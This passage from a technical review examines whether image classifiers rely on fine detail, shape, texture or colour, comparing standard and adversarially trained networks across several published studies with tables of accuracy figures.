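The individual corrections are real despite the selection. If the network is right about a photograph only after filtering, the photograph's fine detail did make the difference. But on a borderline photograph, a 2% crop can also make the difference, so the correction is weak evidence about fine detail in particular. *Natural Jammers* does not report the recovery among the 9,787 photographs that both networks got wrong, which would be a useful comparison, though an imperfect one because those photographs are probably harder.

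### Comparing two standard networks

All 17 comparisons in the study pair a standard network with a robust one. Two standard networks also make different errors from each other, and several teams have counted these differences. The closest match is Zhao and colleagues' comparison of a standard ResNet-50 with a standard ResNet-18. They report that the ResNet-18 was right and the ResNet-50 wrong on 4.30% of ImageNet validation photographs. The shares where only the ResNet-50 was right, both were right, or both were wrong can be calculated from that figure and the two networks' error rates.

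| Compared with a standard ResNet-50 | Both right | Only the ResNet-50 right | Only the other network right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 66.1% | 10.0% | 4.3% | 19.6% |
| Standard ResNet-18 | 65.5% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 20.4% |

The two rows are almost the same. The ResNet-18 is about as accurate as the robust ResNet-50 (69.8% and 70.4%), but it was not trained to resist perturbations. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) reported a slightly higher figure, 4.89%, for photographs that only the ResNet-18 classified correctly.

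Two networks of the same design also make mistakes on different photographs. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, trained two ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights. Exactly one of the two was right on 8.5% of photographs, so each was right alone on about 4.25%. Yan and colleagues compared two standard ResNet-18s and found that only the first was right on 6.44% of photographs, more than the 4.90% that *Natural Jammers* counts as jammed for that design. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that pairs of ResNet-50s gave different answers on 16% of photographs, including cases where both were wrong.

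The existence and size of the jammed group are therefore not evidence that non-robust features mislead the standard network. The group also shrank as the other network became more robust. When the ResNet-50's training limit rose from 0.5 to 3, the jammed share fell from 4.6% to 3.6%, probably because the robust network became less accurate overall.

Groups of equal size could still have different causes. Researchers could test this by repeating the filtering on photographs that the standard ResNet-50 gets wrong and the standard ResNet-18 gets right. If about 32% of these also recover at r = 50, the recovery has nothing to do with robustness. If far fewer recover, the robust network identifies photographs in which fine detail is especially misleading.

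### Fine detail and non-robust features

Even that result would be about fine detail, which is not the same as non-robust features. Under the 2019 definitions, a feature's robustness depends on how large a change is needed to reverse it, not on how finely it varies across the picture. The narrow stripes of a distant zebra are fine detail that a low-pass filter can erase, but their contrast is too strong for a tiny perturbation to hide. Conversely, a faint tint over a whole picture has a very low frequency, yet a small change to every pixel can reverse it.

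Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against standard networks were spread across all frequencies, though with relatively more high-frequency content than photographs have. Standard networks were also sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies. These findings help explain why JPEG compression, which mainly removes fine detail, has failed as a defence against attacks.

The balance also depends on the dataset. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found marked differences between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and those trained on ImageNet or parts of it. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 are vulnerable at both low and high frequencies, while those trained on Tiny-ImageNet are much more vulnerable at low ones. A low-pass filter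 would leave many non-robust features in photographs like those in Tiny-ImageNet.

A closer test of the theory would rebuild the jammed photographs from the robust network's representation, as in the 2019 procedure, and show them to the standard network. The comparison group would be photographs that only a standard ResNet-18 gets right, rebuilt in the same way. If non-robust features cause the errors in jammed photographs, rebuilding should correct the standard network's errors more often in those photographs than in the comparison group.

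## Suppressing shape, texture or colour

Several teams have tested whether image classifiers use shape, texture or colour. These cues are visible properties of a picture, whereas features are computed by a network. Cues are easier to understand than non-robust features, but they are hard to remove one at a time and don't divide neatly into robust and non-robust.

### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture indicate different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 of these pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories. Four convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, had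 classified all of the source pictures correctly.

The team set aside answers that matched neither cue and calculated

shape share = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape share of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and his co-authors concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They attributed this to the training data more than the architecture, because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings had a shape share of 81%.

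The first tests used silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But such pictures look very different from the training data, so low scores on them are hard to interpret. The repainted pictures were meant to look more natural.

### Preference and reliance

Testing a network on images in which two cues conflict shows which one it follows, but not how much it needs either cue in an ordinary photograph, where both point to the same class.

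Suppose a network adds up evidence and needs 2 points to recognise a class. In a photograph of a cat, the shape gives 3 points and the fur gives 4. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" scores 4 and "cat" scores 3, so the network's answer is counted as a texture choice. Yet the network would still recognise an ordinary cat if either cue were removed. It gives texture more weight but relies on neither cue, like the OR circuit in the first section.

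The shape share also doesn't measure how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that gives the shape's class for 8% of pictures and the texture's class for 2% has the same share as one that scores 80% and 20%. The share also depends on which answers are permitted. When convolutional networks could choose among all ImageNet classes, they gave the shape's class for 4% of the pictures and the texture's class for 21%, on average. With a restricted list, the figures for the same networks and pictures were 20% and 30%. The shape share implied by these averages rises from 16% to 40%.

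Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add three objections to the pictures and the procedure:

- The repainted texture often includes colours and pieces of outline from its source.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so there is more of it.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

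### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy the network loses. They use two operations for each cue:

- For shape, patch shuffling cuts the picture into a grid and rearranges the squares, while patch rotation turns each square in place.
- For texture, a bilateral filter smooths the surfaces but largely preserves strong edges, while Gaussian blur smooths everything.
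- For colour, greyscale conversion removes it, while channel shuffling swaps the red, green and blue values.

To check that an operation affects mainly the intended cue, they measured texture by local variation and high-frequency content, and shape by how well the edges match those of the original. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture score and 80% of the shape score. Shuffling the squares of a six-by-six grid left 100% of the texture score and 18% of the shape score. The texture score is capped at 100%, so it would not show any increase caused by new edges where the shuffled squares meet.

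The main experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows how accurate people and networks were on the altered photographs, as a percentage of their accuracy on the originals. "Outline" refers to shuffling a three-by-three grid, and "local shape" to shuffling a six-by-six grid.

| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
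|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training far more than smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy, so the dependence on local shape is not built into the design. CLIP, trained on captioned images, came closest to people.

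The gap between people and networks depends partly on how the networks are scored. A network's answer counted only if the network gave the category a probability above 50%. When the team counted the most probable category instead, ConvNeXtV2 kept 74.8% of its accuracy after local shape was disrupted, close to the figure for people. The figure for the basic ResNet-50 rose only to 36.1%.

The 800 photographs were also mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. In a separate analysis, the team examined each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to check that a few of them did not account for the overall pattern. The average class kept 24% of its accuracy without local shape and 62% with smoothed texture, and 88% of classes depended more on local shape. Exceptions included zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls.

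Part of the disagreement with Geirhos and his co-authors is over what counts as texture. They count a picture full of bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. Each square of the six-by-six grid is about 37 pixels wide, large enough to hold an eye or a patch of fur. Shuffling leaves the inside of each square intact but cuts through any small part that crosses a border. A network that recognises small parts wherever they occur could therefore appear to prefer texture in Geirhos's test and to rely on local shape in the later one.

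Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two cues at once to test networks on the third alone. On everyday photographs, accuracy was highest with only shape, lower with only texture, and almost zero with only colour.

### Everyday, medical and satellite images

The same team trained ResNet-50s on datasets of everyday, medical and satellite images. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy:

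relative accuracy = (accuracy after suppression − chance) ÷ (original accuracy − chance)

For everyday photographs, disrupting shape lowered accuracy by far the most. For satellite images, shape mattered less, and smoothing lowered accuracy more than in either of the other domains, probably because farmland and residential areas look like repeating patterns. Removing colour also lowered accuracy noticeably.

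Networks trained on medical images depended most on colour. Removing it lowered accuracy substantially in most tasks, though not for chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing the images lowered accuracy moderately for bowel tissue and blood cells, and only a little for skin lesions and photographs of the retina. The features a network relies on therefore depend on which cues separate the classes in its data, as well as on its design and training.

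### Calibrating the damage

A larger loss of accuracy can mean that the network relies more on the suppressed cue, or that the operation destroyed more of the information about the class. Jiang, Luo and colleagues raised this objection in July 2026 in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. The edge measures used to check the operations do not show which explanation is correct. For example, moving a whole picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape score but leaves the object as recognisable as before.

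Jiang and colleagues estimate the damage from how well the categories remain separated. They describe each picture by the strength of patterns of various sizes and directions in different regions. They then find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered photographs, and calculate

J = spread between the category averages ÷ spread within the categories

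damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) ÷ J(original pictures)

If J is 4 for the original photographs and 1 after blurring, the damage is 0.75. The calculation doesn't use a neural network, so the scale is the same for every network tested.

The team weakened texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which smoothly warps the picture. They used many strengths of each and compared the networks' accuracy at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion, so texture ranked ahead of shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

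Calibration is only part of the reason, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced patch shuffling with grid distortion. In their uncalibrated results, which used one typical strength of each operation, texture already ranked first for four of the five networks.

| Network | Accuracy kept under blur | Accuracy kept under distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
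| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

At these strengths, only EfficientNet needed calibration for the order to reverse. Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur and found patterns similar to those with the bilateral filter, so the change of shape operation probably matters most.

The two shape operations, patch shuffling and grid distortion, disturb edges by similar amounts. Shuffling left 21% and 15% of the original scores on the two edge measures, and distortion left 22% and 2%. Yet the basic ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy after shuffling, while the ResNet-50 in the later study kept 72% after distortion. Differences in training may explain some of this gap, but shuffling probably also lowers accuracy by creating false edges and mixing pieces of the object with the background. Or distortion may leave small parts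 recognisable and so hardly suppress local shape. Comparing shuffling with blur on the calibrated scale would help to separate the effect of calibration from that of the operation.

The damage scale also has a weakness, because it uses up to 512 numbers per picture but only 800 pictures. The best combinations of those numbers may therefore separate the original photographs partly by accident. Any alteration could then appear to destroy class information just by moving the pictures from their original positions. Three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends.

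The uncalibrated ranking compares how much accuracy a network loses when most of each cue is removed, while the calibrated ranking compares the loss for the same amount of class information removed. If shape carries most of the information in a photograph, a network could lose more accuracy when shape is removed and still be more sensitive to texture on the calibrated scale.

### Adversarially trained networks

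Neither of these comparisons included adversarially trained networks, but several earlier studies did. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, trained three architectures against L2 perturbations of size 3. The average shape share on cue-conflict pictures rose from 25% to 67%.

They then altered photographs that both the standard and robust versions of an architecture had classified correctly. They shuffled patches of some, repainted others in random styles, and turned others into pure black and white images or silhouettes. Each table cell shows the standard network's accuracy, then the robust network's.

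| Architecture | Scrambled | Stylised | Black and white | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 34.6% / 16.9% | 6.3% / 9.1% | 20.1% / 35.3% | 7.7% / 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 49.7% / 31.2% | 13.7% / 12.5% | 43.5% / 44.6% | 10.2% / 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 58.0% / 34.5% | 10.7% / 15.6% | 17.0% / 53.9% | 4.0% / 22.3% |

Robust networks did worse than standard ones when scrambling destroyed the shape. They usually did better when the texture was missing or misleading, although GoogLeNet was an exception on stylised pictures. The choice of photographs may exaggerate how much worse robust networks did on scrambled pictures. For ResNet-50, the test included about 94% of the photographs that the robust network classified correctly, but only 72% of those that the standard network did. The robust network had therefore probably classified more of the test photographs correctly by a narrow margin,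 so any alteration could lead it to misclassify them. Its gains on silhouettes are more convincing because it made them despite this likely disadvantage.

Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary photographs, which might itself affect their behaviour. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, controlled for this by stopping a standard network's training early. It scored 69.0% on Caltech-256, a set of photographs of objects, and an adversarially trained network scored 69.8%. After stylisation, the standard network still correctly classified 9.8% of the pictures it had got right before, and the adversarially trained network 21.6%, so lower accuracy does not explain the robust network's advantage.

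*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) compared networks with people on pictures from the 16 categories. For the cue-conflict pictures, only answers that match the shape count in the table. XCiT is a vision transformer.

| | Silhouettes | Line drawings of edges | Sketches | Stylised | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 48.1% | 23.8% | 61.3% | 34.4% | 17.4% |
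| ResNet-50, L2, 3 | 60.6% | 25.6% | 59.4% | 41.8% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity, 4/255 | 58.8% | 25.6% | 60.5% | 43.3% | 43.1% |
| XCiT, standard | 61.9% | 37.5% | 71.1% | 57.8% | 25.6% |
| XCiT, L-infinity, 4/255 | 63.8% | 31.9% | 70.8% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| People | 75.3% | 87.1% | 91.6% | 47.1% | 77.6% |

The largest change is on the cue-conflict pictures, where a network can improve just by responding less to texture. If the elephant skin in the earlier example gave 2 points instead of 4, "cat" would win by 3 to 2 even though the network used shape no better. The robust ResNet-50s also gained 11 to 13 points on silhouettes, which contain no competing texture. But they got only three more of the 160 edge drawings right and did slightly worse on sketches. Adversarial training lowered the transformer's accuracy on stylised pictures and edge drawings. Adversarial training seems to reduce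 the influence of texture more reliably than it improves the recognition of shape.

Kim and colleagues tested the two cues in separate pictures to avoid the conflict. They showed pure shapes, such as a clock or an hourglass, and pure textures, such as brain coral or the skin of a strawberry, and measured

sensitivity = average of 1 ÷ (rank of the correct class among all classes)

A network scores 1 for a picture if it ranks the correct class first and 0.5 if it ranks it second. Twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s differed strongly from a standard one in their preference between shape and texture on the old cue-conflict pictures, but not significantly on the new ones (p = 0.489). Adversarial training did not increase sensitivity to either cue. A sample of twelve networks could be too small to detect a modest shift, but the result makes it doubtful that adversarial training produces a general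 preference for shape.

### Where shape and robustness part ways

As with fine detail, a feature's robustness depends on how large a change is needed to reverse it, not on whether it responds to shape or texture. An attacker limited to 8/255 can darken the bright side of an edge by eight brightness steps and lighten the dark side by eight. This erases any edge with a contrast of up to 16 steps, including the outline of a white bear on snow. A honeycomb pattern may have a contrast of 100 steps and survive the same attack. A bold texture can therefore be more robust than a faint outline. This may be why the adversarially trained networks showed no clear shift on Kim and colleagues' pure textures, many of which are bold.

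Robust networks do respond to textures. Chen and colleagues labelled the units of each network by the kind of pattern that activated them. The robust GoogLeNet had 34% more texture units and 102% more colour units than the standard one, but 20% fewer units for whole objects. When they switched off units one at a time, they found that texture units also mattered for recognising shapes. Many units seem to respond to simple patterns that can be part of either a shape or a texture.

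The comparison also depends on how texture is removed. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, found that a robust network overtook a standard one after repeated median filtering, which removes weak edges and keeps strong ones. It did not do so after Gaussian blur, which weakens all edges. This is better explained by the robust network relying on strong edges than by it relying on shape itself.

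Colour is also neither purely robust nor purely non-robust. Itazuri and colleagues reversed the colours of ImageNet photographs. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 32.4%, and a robust one's from 71.5% to 23.3%. Strong colours can be robust features, because a small perturbation cannot turn a large yellow area blue. The robust network seems to depend on them at least as much as the standard one does.

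A strong preference for shape does not guarantee robustness. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s. Shape share did not correlate significantly with robustness to PGD among the networks without adversarial training. Among the adversarially trained networks, robustness peaked at a shape share of about 50%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on the development of human vision produced a higher shape share than adversarial training.

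Zhang and Zhu's results show even more clearly that a network can become much less dependent on texture and still have almost no resistance to a strong attack. They trained two networks on Tiny-ImageNet against the one-step fast gradient sign method. Under their PGD attack, these networks scored 0.01% and 0.13%, practically the same as a standard network. On stylised versions of pictures that each network had classified correctly, the two scored 15.1% and 20.2%, while the standard network scored 7.3%. A network trained against PGD scored 18.8% on the stylised pictures and 14.3% under the PGD attack.
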